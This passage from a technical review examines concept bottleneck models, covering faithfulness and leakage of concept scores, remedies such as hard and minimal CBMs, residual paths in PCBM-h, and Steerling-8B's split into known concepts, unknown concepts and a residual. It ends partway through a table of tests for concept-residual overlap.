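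The task was to classify images of a single object, and random guessing would be right 1 time in 36 (2.8%). Each model's concept scores went to two heads. One was trained on the scores in the usual way. The other applied the true rule that connects concepts to classes, so it could succeed only if the scores measured the concepts they were named after.

The models learned their concepts from different sources. Some were post-hoc CBMs, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced. These learned from correct labels but different kinds of images. Others were label-free CBMs (LF-CBMs), which normally learn from scores that a model such as CLIP assigns to each image. The last was Srivastava and colleagues' own model, VLG-CBM, which gets its labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that searches images for objects described in text. All numbers are percentages.

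| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Trained head | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task, correct labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Images from the task, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Images from the task, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
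| Images from the task, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Images from the task, labels from Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained head was almost perfect every time, so its accuracy did not reveal any problem with the concepts. A "striped" detector that actually responds to something else can still help separate the classes, because a trained head learns to use whatever the detector responds to. Under the true rule, accuracy fell to 21% for concepts learned from abstract patterns and to 4%, barely above chance, for VLG-CBM.

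The 4% is probably not typical of VLG-CBM on photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the poor labels to Grounding DINO having been trained on natural images, which differ from these geometric shapes on white backgrounds. But with the trained head, anyone who measured only accuracy would have missed the failure.

Average concept accuracy can also mislead. VLG-CBM had an average concept accuracy of 85%, higher than either LF-CBM with machine-made labels, yet it did far worse under the true rule. Each object has only one shape, one color and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given image, and a detector that misses nearly every concept is still right most of the time. Accuracy was only 70% for the concepts from images of several objects that all shared the concept, even though their directions were almost identical to the correct ones (a cosine similarity of 0.97).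 The low accuracy probably reflects a badly placed cutoff between "present" and "absent".

Comparing directions isn't a reliable test either. The LF-CBM that learned from partly random labels had 98% concept accuracy, but its concept vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the correct ones. This is possible if the embeddings hardly vary in most directions, because two vectors can then differ greatly in those directions while their scores for any given image are nearly equal.

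Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two causes of unfaithful concepts. One is a difference between the images used to learn the concept and the images in the task. To estimate this difference, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The more easily the classifier separates them, the more they expect the concept detectors to fail on the task. The estimate correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy on Elements, and above 0.85 in a comparison between Broden and CUB. It requires no concept labels for the task.

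The second cause is systematic labeling mistakes. Suppose a linear detector learns from labels c̃ when the correct labels are c. They show that the detector is still the best possible one for the correct labels if the average of

(c̃ − c)x

is zero, in other words, if the mistakes are unrelated to the embeddings. Random mistakes meet this condition on average, which explains why the model with 25% wrong labels did so well. If a labeler marks every picture of water as containing a boat, however, the "boat" detector learns to respond to water.

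They suggest choosing between labelers by the correlation between labeling mistakes and embeddings. By this measure, Grounding DINO was slightly better than CLIP and DINOv3 (0.142 against 0.152 and 0.155, where lower is better), even though VLG-CBM, the model that used it, was by far the worst under the true rule. VLG-CBM differs from LF-CBM in more than its labeler, but the result suggests that this correlation is not enough to pick a labeler, since the size of the mistakes also matters.

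### How discarded information returns

Even accurate concept scores can contain information about other concepts. Suppose the first number of an embedding is always 2 for striped animals and 0 for others, and the third number is 1 for orange animals and 0 for others. A "striped" detector with the vector (1, 0, 0.1) gives an orange striped animal a score of 2.1 and a white striped animal a score of 2.0. Any sensible cutoff identifies the stripes correctly, but a head can also use the difference of 0.1 to tell the colors apart. This is called leakage, because color information still reaches the head after the model has formally discarded everything except "striped", and the detector's accuracy does not reveal it.

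Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of classifying cats and dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so these concepts don't distinguish them. But a model might score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats, and do the reverse for dogs. The head can then identify the animal correctly by comparing the two scores, while a person who reads them sees only that both concepts are present.

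Concept detectors can pass on extra information even when they are trained separately from the head, so that training does not reward them for doing so. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network on the rest to detect two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze that network and trained a second one to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. True concept labels would be useless for this because both concepts were absent from every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

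A continuous score depends on how far an input lies from the detector's boundary. Even if every image is on the "no" side, some are closer to the boundary than others, and these distances contain information about what the digits look like. In this dataset, the score for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most. That direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

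Leakage made up for a missing concept in another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. The label depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the jointly trained concept model had concepts for only the first two. Knowing only the signs of those two numbers allows at most 75% accuracy, because half the time the signs differ and the third number decides the label. The model was right more than 90% of the time. Each of its two concept scores carried information about the third number, although the numbers were unrelated in the data.

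The amount of leakage depends partly on technical choices unrelated to the concepts. In a third experiment, true labels for three concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy, while a model's scores for the same concepts reached 95.9%. Limiting the scores to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function reduced that accuracy to 89.5%. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that such accuracies shouldn't be used to measure how closely the concepts relate to the task.

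Leakage and unfaithful concepts are separate problems. Schmalwasser and colleagues applied an existing leakage measure to two models on Elements. The model with the better concepts, which had perfect concept accuracy, leaked more (0.56) than the model that had learned from abstract patterns (0.41).

### Measuring leakage

The early experiments used tasks for which the researchers knew how well the true concepts could do. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed two measures for more general use. The first, concepts-task leakage, compares what a score and the true concept label reveal about the task:

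CTL = I(S; Y)/H(Y) − I(C; Y)/H(Y)

S is the score for one concept, C is its true label and Y is the task label. The measure sets negative values to zero and averages over all concepts. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, all of them furry. The true label "fur" gives no information about which animal is present, so I(C; Y) = 0. If the "fur" score is always higher for cats than for dogs, the score fully determines the animal, so I(S; Y) = H(Y) and the leakage is 1, the maximum.

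The second measure, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. It is positive if the scores for two concepts are more closely related than their true labels are. Parisini and colleagues found that it was usually the less important of the two measures.

As a check, they compared both measures with the effect of intervening on every concept at once. This removes leaked information, so the accuracy of a head that relied on it falls. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the size of this fall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

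Ordinary accuracy did not reveal these differences. On images of simple 3D shapes, two models predicted every concept and task label correctly. Their training differed only in the weight given to the concept labels. When both received the true concept values, the model trained with more weight on the concepts lost no accuracy, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than a head trained on true concepts.

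Parisini and colleagues found that incomplete concept sets made leakage worse. They removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, which lowered the accuracy of a head trained on true concept labels from nearly 100% to between 66% and 84%. They trained concept models on the full and reduced sets, with low, medium or high weight on the concept labels. Leakage was greater with the reduced set in 14 of 15 comparisons. Giving the concept labels more weight generally lowered leakage, but it usually didn't prevent the extra leakage from missing concepts.

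A complete concept set doesn't guarantee that the concepts are meaningful either. If the task depends on the concepts nonlinearly but the head is linear, the model can store the combinations the head cannot compute in its concept scores. This mismatch increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

Parisini and colleagues were especially critical of concept embedding models, which give the head a vector for each concept instead of a single number, leaving much more room for extra information. They cite earlier results in which such models kept essentially the same accuracy on CUB after losing up to 90% of their concepts, so that accuracy isn't evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

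Both measures need true concept labels, which most post-hoc CBMs lack. Concepts-task leakage is also computed one score at a time, so it can miss information found only in combinations of scores. In the example of cats and dogs, the difference between the "fur" and "tail" scores could identify the animal even if each score alone carried little information. Similarly, a thousand random scores could together determine the class even if each was almost uninformative by itself.

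### Binary scores

The most direct remedy is to give the head only a yes or a no for each concept. This is called a hard CBM, while a soft CBM passes on probabilities or other continuous scores. In the striped example, scores of 2.0 and 2.1 both become "yes", so they no longer carry information about the color. Rounding also breaks an assumption of Schmalwasser and colleagues' proof, because it can't be reversed.

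Havasi and colleagues compared the two types on CUB. The first column below counts an image as correct only if the model gets all 112 concepts right, which is stricter than the usual concept accuracy.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, full weight on concept labels | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, a hundredth of that weight | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

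The second soft model almost never got all the concepts right but was the best at naming the species. Correcting the concepts also did not help soft models of this kind. Many predictions stayed wrong even after the researchers supplied every true concept value, because this removed the information that the scores had carried.

The last row shows the improvement Havasi and colleagues propose. An ordinary hard CBM predicts each concept separately, so it can't take into account that "fur" and "scales" rarely occur together. Their version predicts the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions. This nearly closed the gap in species accuracy, though the comparison isn't perfectly even because the hard models had a two-layer head and the soft models a linear one. From the times they report, training the sequential model took about five times as much computing time as training a soft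 model on CUB, and about seven times as much on a dataset of hospital records.

CUB is a favorable case for hard models because its 112 concepts are enough to identify the species. When the concepts are incomplete, a hard CBM can't be much more accurate than a head trained on the true concept labels, which reached between 66% and 84% in Parisini and colleagues' experiments with reduced concept sets. They recommend checking whether the concepts are complete before building a model. If even flexible heads can't predict the task from the true concept labels, the set is incomplete, and the model will either lose accuracy or leak.

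Binary scores don't make concepts meaningful either. Mahinpei and colleagues defined random concepts by drawing random flat boundaries through a set of digit images and labeling each image by the side it fell on. They then predicted whether the digit was odd or even, which a similar network could do with 99% accuracy directly from the pixels:

| Random concepts | Binary labels | Continuous scores |
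|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Rounding removed much of the information, and the gap grew with the number of concepts. Still, 100 meaningless yes-or-no answers predicted the label much better than chance. There is no leakage in the strict sense, since the binary labels contain exactly what their definitions specify, but those definitions don't correspond to anything a person would recognize.

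### Penalizing extra information

Another approach keeps the scores continuous but trains the model to remove extra information from them. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary CBMs have no mechanism for this. Training requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not prevent it from containing other information. In principle, a score's sign could indicate whether an animal is striped while its decimals encode the rest of the image.

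The minimal CBM adds a penalty on I(S; X | C), the information that a score S contains about the input X beyond the true concept label C. This is hard to calculate directly, but under the method's assumptions it reduces to a squared error. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score toward +3 if the concept is present and toward −3 if it is absent. It therefore penalizes any consistent difference between the "striped" scores of two striped animals, and random noise added to the scores during training makes small differences hard to use.

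To test this, they left some known attributes out of the concept set and measured how much the scores still revealed about them. Zero percent would mean that the scores give no information about these attributes beyond what the true concept labels give. The first two datasets below contain images of simple objects, and the task was to identify the object's shape.

| | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
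|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information, ordinary CBM | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| Extra information, strongest penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Task accuracy, ordinary CBM | 99.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Task accuracy, strongest penalty | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% |
| Task accuracy, hard sequential CBM | 24.2% | 29.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% |

The MPI3D results show most clearly how much leakage can contribute. Every model predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy, so the hard CBM received essentially the true concept labels, but its task accuracy was only 24.2%. The ordinary CBM reached 99.9%. The difference must have come almost entirely from information outside the concepts. Someone who checked only the ordinary CBM's concept and task accuracy would not have detected this leakage.

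Ordinary CBMs also kept information irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, their scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which has nothing to do with its shape. The penalty eliminated this information even at its weakest setting.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower task accuracy isn't a defect, because it shows that the model relies less on information outside the concepts. That is reasonable if the aim is a complete explanation, but a model whose accuracy falls from 99.9% to 24.9% is useless to someone who needs accurate predictions. On CUB, a medium penalty kept accuracy at 77.4% and reduced the extra information to 2.8%, but this reduction is within the variation between runs.

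The penalty had little effect on CIFAR-10, where the strongest setting removed only about a twentieth of the extra information. The researchers acknowledge that removing all of it is still difficult for datasets with very varied images. On Shapes3D, their measure of extra information covers only the color of the floor and walls. The weakest penalty reduced the measured amount to 2.5%, but task accuracy was still 100%, compared with 29.7% for the hard CBM, so the scores must still have carried information about the shape that the measure missed.

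The method also needs true concept labels during training, and someone must choose the penalty strength. In a real application, nobody knows which attributes are missing, so nobody can measure the extra information as the paper does. The paper suggests relying on other statistics that compare the scores with the concept labels.

### Limiting the number of concepts

Random vectors reach high accuracy because the head can combine many of them. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the number of non-zero weights in the head divided by the number of classes. An NEC of 5 means the model uses five concepts per class on average, few enough for a person to check.

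They tested several models at this limit, including LaBo from the previous section, along with random vectors. The encoder is a version of CLIP in the first three columns and ResNet-18, an image network without a text encoder, in the last.

| Accuracy at NEC = 5 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB | CUB, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| LF-CBM | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
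| LaBo | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% | – |
| VLG-CBM | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP, random vectors came close to the best models without a tight limit but fell far behind with one. The limit was much less effective with ResNet-18, where random vectors beat LF-CBM by 15 points. One possible reason is that there were 512 random vectors, so training the head could select the five most useful for each species.

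Limiting the number of concepts a model uses also makes its explanations more faithful. Like PCBM-ReD, many models show people only the top few of the concepts they use. When Srivastava and colleagues removed all but the five largest weights for each class on CUB, 49% of LF-CBM's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's and 98% of LM4CV's. The five concepts displayed were therefore often not enough to produce the prediction they were supposed to explain. For VLG-CBM, which is trained with the limit in place, only 0.12% of predictions changed.

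Limiting the number of concepts lowers accuracy more in some models than in others. On ImageNet with CLIP, VLG-CBM's accuracy at five concepts per class was only three points below its average over limits from 5 to 30, while LaBo's was 21 points below its own average. LM4CV, which instead limits the total number of concepts, did even worse, with 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet when all the classes shared five concepts.

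But NEC counts concepts regardless of what they mean. If the concept scores actually detected the classes themselves, the model would need only one concept per class and would do extremely well on this test. Something similar may be happening in VLG-CBM, which labels each training image by using Grounding DINO to detect only the concepts listed for that image's class. A bird with a long curved beak can't receive the label "long curved beak" unless the phrase is on its species' list. The concept labels therefore contain information about the class, and the detectors can learn it.

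De Santis and colleagues identify this labeling method as a source of leakage in VLG-CBM. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that VLG-CBM was the only model to largely avoid leakage on one dataset, though it predicted the labels poorly. But on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, its leakage score was 92%, compared with 41% for an ordinary CBM and 42% for LaBo.

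De Santis and colleagues try to avoid the problem in their own model by choosing the images to label from all classes and asking about the same concept in each. They also extend NEC to individual decisions with a measure called the number of contributing concepts. Limiting the number of concepts makes an explanation short enough to check, but someone still has to compare the concept scores with the images.

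## Keeping the residual as a separate path to the prediction

A residual path usually recovers most of the accuracy lost by predicting from concepts alone, but part of each prediction then can't be traced to a named concept. PCBM-h, an image classifier from 2022, uses a second predictor for the residual alongside the concept-based one. Steerling-8B, a language model from 2026, adds the residual back to the concepts before predicting each word.

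### A second predictor beside the concepts

PCBM-h is the hybrid form of the post-hoc CBM (PCBM) of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. They first train a PCBM in the usual way, with a linear head g that predicts from the concept scores s. They then freeze g and train a second predictor, r, to minimize the average of

L(g(s) + r(x), y)

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. Since g can no longer change, r learns to correct the concept head's errors. The approach comes from statistics, where analysts sometimes fit a simple model and then fit a more flexible one to what the first leaves unexplained.

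The "residual" in PCBM-h is therefore an error in the prediction, and r still receives the whole embedding x, not just e.

In the experiments, r was linear. The concept scores are also linear in x, so the sum of g and r is a linear head on the embedding. It can equal any linear head, because r can supply the difference between that head's weights and those implied by g. PCBM-h can therefore match a standard linear classifier even if its concepts are useless. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that a PCBM's accuracy is weak evidence for its concepts, and a PCBM-h's accuracy is even weaker evidence.

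The second predictor, r, can also change a concept's effect on the prediction. In the zebra–tiger example, x = (2, 1.5, 1), and the score for "striped" is 2. Suppose the concept head gives "striped" a weight of 0.5, which adds 1 to the margin in favor of zebra. If r has the weights (0, 0, −2), it adds only the missing information about color, and the margin becomes −1, or tiger. But r could instead learn the weights (−0.5, 0, −2). The −0.5 cancels the concept head's weight, so stripes no longer affect the prediction, while the explanation still lists "striped" as evidence for zebra.

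Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. PCBM-h has the same concept weights as the PCBM, but the net effect of a concept may differ. Removing r recovers the original PCBM, so the two predictions for an image are easy to compare.

### How much accuracy the second predictor recovers

The results below are accuracies for CIFAR and CUB, and average precision for COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes. HAM10000 and ISIC, which contain photographs of skin lesions, are scored on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

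| Dataset | Concepts | Original model | Concepts only (PCBM) | With second predictor (PCBM-h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | 170 | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The second predictor closed between 76% and 94% of the gap. It helped most on CIFAR-100, where Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that 170 general concepts are too few to separate 100 classes. They describe the PCBM as matching the original model on both skin lesion datasets, but the gap on ISIC is 0.085. The ISIC result for PCBM-h is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.056.

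The second predictor adds less when the concepts are better. With 527 concepts from CLIP's text encoder, the PCBM scored 0.600 on CIFAR-100 and PCBM-h scored 0.691, a gain of 9 points. The gain was 16 points with the 170 concepts from labeled photographs.

On CUB, missing concepts are probably not the main problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained an ordinary CBM on the same fixed encoder and the same 112 concepts, but with concept labels for every training image. It reached 0.629, slightly above the original model, although leakage may have helped it. The PCBM had only 50 pairs of images per concept, so its second predictor may mostly be compensating for imprecise concept vectors.

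The gap also varies widely in recent results. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) compares a PCBM, using concept vectors learned from examples, with a linear head on eight datasets. The PCBM was within about 2 percentage points of the linear head on five of them, but 5 points behind on CelebA, 6 on MonuMAI and 20 on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds (58.9% against 78.8%). Another concept model, PS-CBM, reached 80.4% on FunnyBirds, so not all concept models have the PCBM's loss there.

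### When the second predictor overrides the concepts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked how often PCBM-h and the PCBM make the same prediction on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two mostly agreed when the PCBM was confident, and disagreed mainly when its confidence was low and its prediction was likely to be wrong. The researchers conclude that the residual predictor changes the PCBM's prediction only to correct mistakes.

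Even if this is right, the residual often changes the prediction. Adding it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52% to 68%, so PCBM-h was right and the concepts alone were wrong for at least 16% of the images, or almost a quarter of those it classified correctly. For each of these images, the concept head predicts a different class, so its top concepts can't explain the model's answer.

Agreement doesn't show that the concepts decided the outcome either. The researchers found that the second predictor changed the model's confidence less when the PCBM was already confident. But changes in confidence are a poor measure of influence when confidence is near 100%. With two classes, a margin of 6 gives 99.8% confidence and a margin of 4 gives 98.2%, so the second predictor could remove a third of the margin while lowering confidence by less than two percentage points.

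The paper notes that the second predictor may dominate when the concepts are insufficient and leaves ways of limiting it to future work. Its analysis does not cover the skin lesion datasets, where doctors would have the most reason to check an explanation.

### The cost in control

Keeping the whole embedding also makes a model harder to edit. Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the earlier editing test on PCBM-h, using the same ten tasks from the MetaShift dataset. One task was to recognize tables after training only on tables with dogs. Even after someone sets the weight of "dog" to zero, the second predictor can still detect the dog in x.

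They also ran a study in which 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, edited models for nine similar tasks. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. Nobody told them what the misleading object was. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Edit | PCBM | PCBM-h |
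|---|---|---|
| **Known misleading concept (10 tasks)** | | |
| Set its weight to zero | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Also scale up the remaining weights | +9.3 | +5.8 |
| Retrain on images from the test setting | +20.2 | +19.0 |
| **User study (9 tasks)** | | |
| Remove random concepts from the top ten | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Remove the volunteers' choices | +9.9 | +9.4 |
| Remove the choices that work best on test images | +12.0 | +12.4 |
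| Retrain on images from the test setting | +20.4 | +22.4 |

When the misleading concept was known, the best edit raised PCBM-h's accuracy about 60% as much as it raised the PCBM's. This is consistent with the second predictor retaining information about the object, but the evidence is limited. The PCBM gained more in six of the ten tasks, PCBM-h gained more in three, and neither changed in one. Most of these accuracies come from only 50 test images, and the average difference between the two models is about twice its standard error.

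In the user study, the gains were almost equal. All 30 volunteers improved average accuracy, and they needed about 34 seconds per task. The study differed from the first experiment in ways that could matter, since its concepts came from CLIP's text encoder and the volunteers removed between three and four concepts per task instead of one. Removing several related concepts may have a large effect on the concept head, even if the second predictor still detects the object. The experiments did not vary these factors separately, so it is unclear how much a second predictor reduces control in general.

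### A language model with known and unknown concepts

The company Guide Labs built a residual path into a much larger model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, meaning it learned to fill in hidden tokens, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly one token after another.

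For each token position, the network produces a vector h with 4,096 numbers, which plays the role of the embedding x. An ordinary language model would pass h straight to its head, which gives every token in the vocabulary a logit. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of 33,732 known concepts. An automated system named these concepts and labeled the training text with them before training. The second part, u, is a weighted sum of 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. Every concept has its own vector and a score between 0 and 1. The last part, ε, is whatever remains.

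The concept labels apply to short passages of text, not to single tokens. For each known concept, training combines the scores k₁, k₂, … of the hidden tokens in a passage into one probability:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Ten tokens with a score of 0.2 each would give 0.89. The model therefore has to decide for itself which tokens express the concept.

Training also pushes u to match h minus the known concepts' part, so the unknown concepts learn to represent the residual that the known ones leave. A further penalty discourages the known and unknown parts from varying together. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains how the company interprets an unknown concept after training, by looking at which tokens its vector favors most. Until someone has done this successfully, u is as much a part of the residual as ε is for a person who wants an explanation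 in words.

The three parts always add up to h, so splitting the vector does not by itself change any prediction. The concepts can shape the model only through training. Madsen and colleagues discourage the model from relying on ε by applying dropout, which randomly removes some of ε, at a rate of 10% for most of the training and 30% in the final stage.

The exact sum also complicates editing. If someone sets a concept's score to zero and the model then recomputes ε, ε increases by the amount removed and the prediction stays the same. An edit must therefore hold ε fixed or be made elsewhere in the model. To strengthen a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its vector to the network's internal vectors in several layers before the split.

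At first, about a third of the concepts they tested did not respond to edits of the vectors at any strength, so they added short training phases to teach the model to respond. Afterwards, another AI model rated the output 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the intended concept and 1.06 out of 2 for writing quality. Describing the concept in the prompt, which they tested on an earlier version of the model, scored 0.91 and 1.59. Editing the vectors seems to express a concept more strongly than prompting does, but with considerably worse writing.

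### What concept contribution measures

Because the head is linear, the logit of each token splits into three terms, one for each part of h. If W is the head's weight vector for the token, Madsen and colleagues define the concept contribution as

(|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |ε·W|)

They average this over predictions on text that the model did not see during training. For the finished base model, the result was 0.876.

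The numerator includes the unknown concepts, so a model could score close to 1 with almost no contribution from the known ones. The score therefore doesn't mean that known concepts explain 87.6% of each prediction.

A high concept contribution doesn't guarantee that the residual is unimportant either, because the formula ignores signs. Suppose the known concepts add 6 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is 11/12, or 0.92, but removing the residual halves the logit from 2 to 1. Conversely, if ε adds the same amount to every token's logit, it lowers the concept contribution without affecting any prediction, because predictions depend only on differences between logits.

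A model without ε always has a concept contribution of exactly 1, because the third term disappears and the numerator and denominator become identical. This would be true even if every concept vector were random, so the perfect score is not evidence that the model has learned better concepts.

### Training without the residual

Madsen and colleagues tested whether a language model can do without ε. They trained two versions of a smaller model, one with ε and one without. The model had about 1.5 billion parameters before they added the concept layer. The paper gives the amount of training text as 30 billion tokens in one place and 20 billion in another.

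The version without ε was clearly worse. Its validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts new text, was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage, it scored about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the version with ε. Guessing would give 0.25, so removing ε eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over chance. The researchers kept the residual in Steerling-8B partly because they could not tell how the performance gap would grow in a larger model. Steerling-8B's main training run used at least 40 times as much text as this experiment.

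Part of the penalty may come from how the model stores its unknown concepts. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues build all the unknown concept vectors from the same 256 directions, so u can cover at most 256 of the smaller model's 2,304 dimensions, however many unknown concepts there are. In a separate experiment that kept ε, removing this restriction raised the concept contribution from about 0.80 to 0.90. The researchers changed only one setting in each experiment, so they did not test a model with unrestricted unknown concepts and no residual.

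*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier model from the same company that had no ε, so its head received only k + u. On five benchmarks, its accuracy almost matched that of ordinary models of the same size. This is hard to reconcile with the large penalty in the later experiment, unless much of the difference comes from details such as the 256-direction limit, which the earlier description doesn't mention.

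*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model's release, reports a different test, in which removing ε from the finished model had "only a small effect" on several benchmarks. The two results can both be right, because dropout had already trained the 8-billion-parameter model to cope when parts of ε were missing. The residual might also matter more during training, when the model's concept scores are still unreliable, than afterwards.

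### How the residual's share changes with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models, with up to 5 billion parameters, to see how concept contribution depends on scale. They used four compute budgets, ranging from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Concept contribution tended to rise with compute, both in diffusion models and in models that predict one token at a time.

It is less clear whether the residual's share would eventually disappear. For the diffusion models, Madsen and colleagues fitted one curve to compute alone and another to the number of parameters and training tokens separately:

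| | Compute only | Parameters and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Predicted contribution for Steerling-8B | 0.915 | 0.844 |
| Actual contribution | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| Limit at unlimited scale | 1.000 | 0.864 |
| 90% interval for the limit | 0.851–1.000 | 0.852–0.882 |

The residual's share shrinks toward zero in the first curve and levels off at about 14% in the second. The second curve fits the small models better, though it has more free parameters. Steerling-8B falls between the two predictions. It used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the series, so neither prediction was likely to be exact.

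Training choices also affect the concept contribution. Steerling-8B's was 0.851 after the main training run, 0.876 after the final stage of base training and 0.893 after further training to follow instructions. The first increase coincided with the higher dropout rate on ε, so compute is not the only possible explanation.

Across the same series of models, Madsen and colleagues describe the performance loss from the concept layer as a small, fixed offset that doesn't grow with scale. The layer's share of all parameters also falls, from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B. But all of these concept models keep ε, so their heads can still use everything in h. The small loss therefore applies to adding named concepts alongside a residual, not to replacing the residual with concepts.

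### Steerling-8B and its peers

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size, all released between 2023 and 2025. The table gives average scores in percent, taken over seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
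| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores 6 points below the average of its peers and 16 points below the best of them. Those peers used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After training to follow instructions, the model is 12 points below the average. LLaDA is perhaps the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model, and it leads by 10 points before instruction training and 21 points after.

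The concept layer is only one possible cause of these gaps. Steerling-8B also used less compute. Its main training run included little mathematics and code, and the later stages of that run hid too many tokens at once, which lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The final stage of base training corrected the data and masking problems and raised the MMLU score by 17 points, though it may not have made up for them entirely. Measuring directly how much the concept layer lowers scores at this size would require an ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same text.

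## When the residual repeats the concepts, and what happens to interventions

Correcting a concept may barely change a prediction if the residual path contains the same information. Suppose a bird classifier computes two numbers from a photograph, a score c for "red wing" and an unnamed residual r, and its prediction head uses both. If the model mistakes a reflection for red feathers, a user can correct c from 1 to 0. But r keeps its old value, and if it also tracks red wings, the prediction may stay the same.

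For example, let the margin of a red-winged species over a brown one be

margin = c + 3r − 2

Before the correction, c and r are both 1 and the margin is +2. Setting c to 0 lowers the margin to +1, so the model still predicts the red-winged species. If the head used only the concept, with a margin of 4c − 2, the same correction would lower the margin from +2 to −2 and change the prediction. If c and r are equal for every training image, both heads make the same predictions during training, so training for accuracy doesn't favor either one.

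*Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026) calls this duplication concept-residual overlap. It is the reverse of leakage, where the concept scores carry extra information. Overlap is possible because the model learns r, and nothing in ordinary training stops r from encoding the named concepts again.

### Three tests for overlap

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tests, each of which changes part of the head's input and measures accuracy again. The table shows the results to expect if the residual and the concepts don't overlap.

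| Test | If the concepts are complete | If they are useful but incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the concepts: use their true values | Accuracy matches a model with no residual | Accuracy exceeds a model with no residual |
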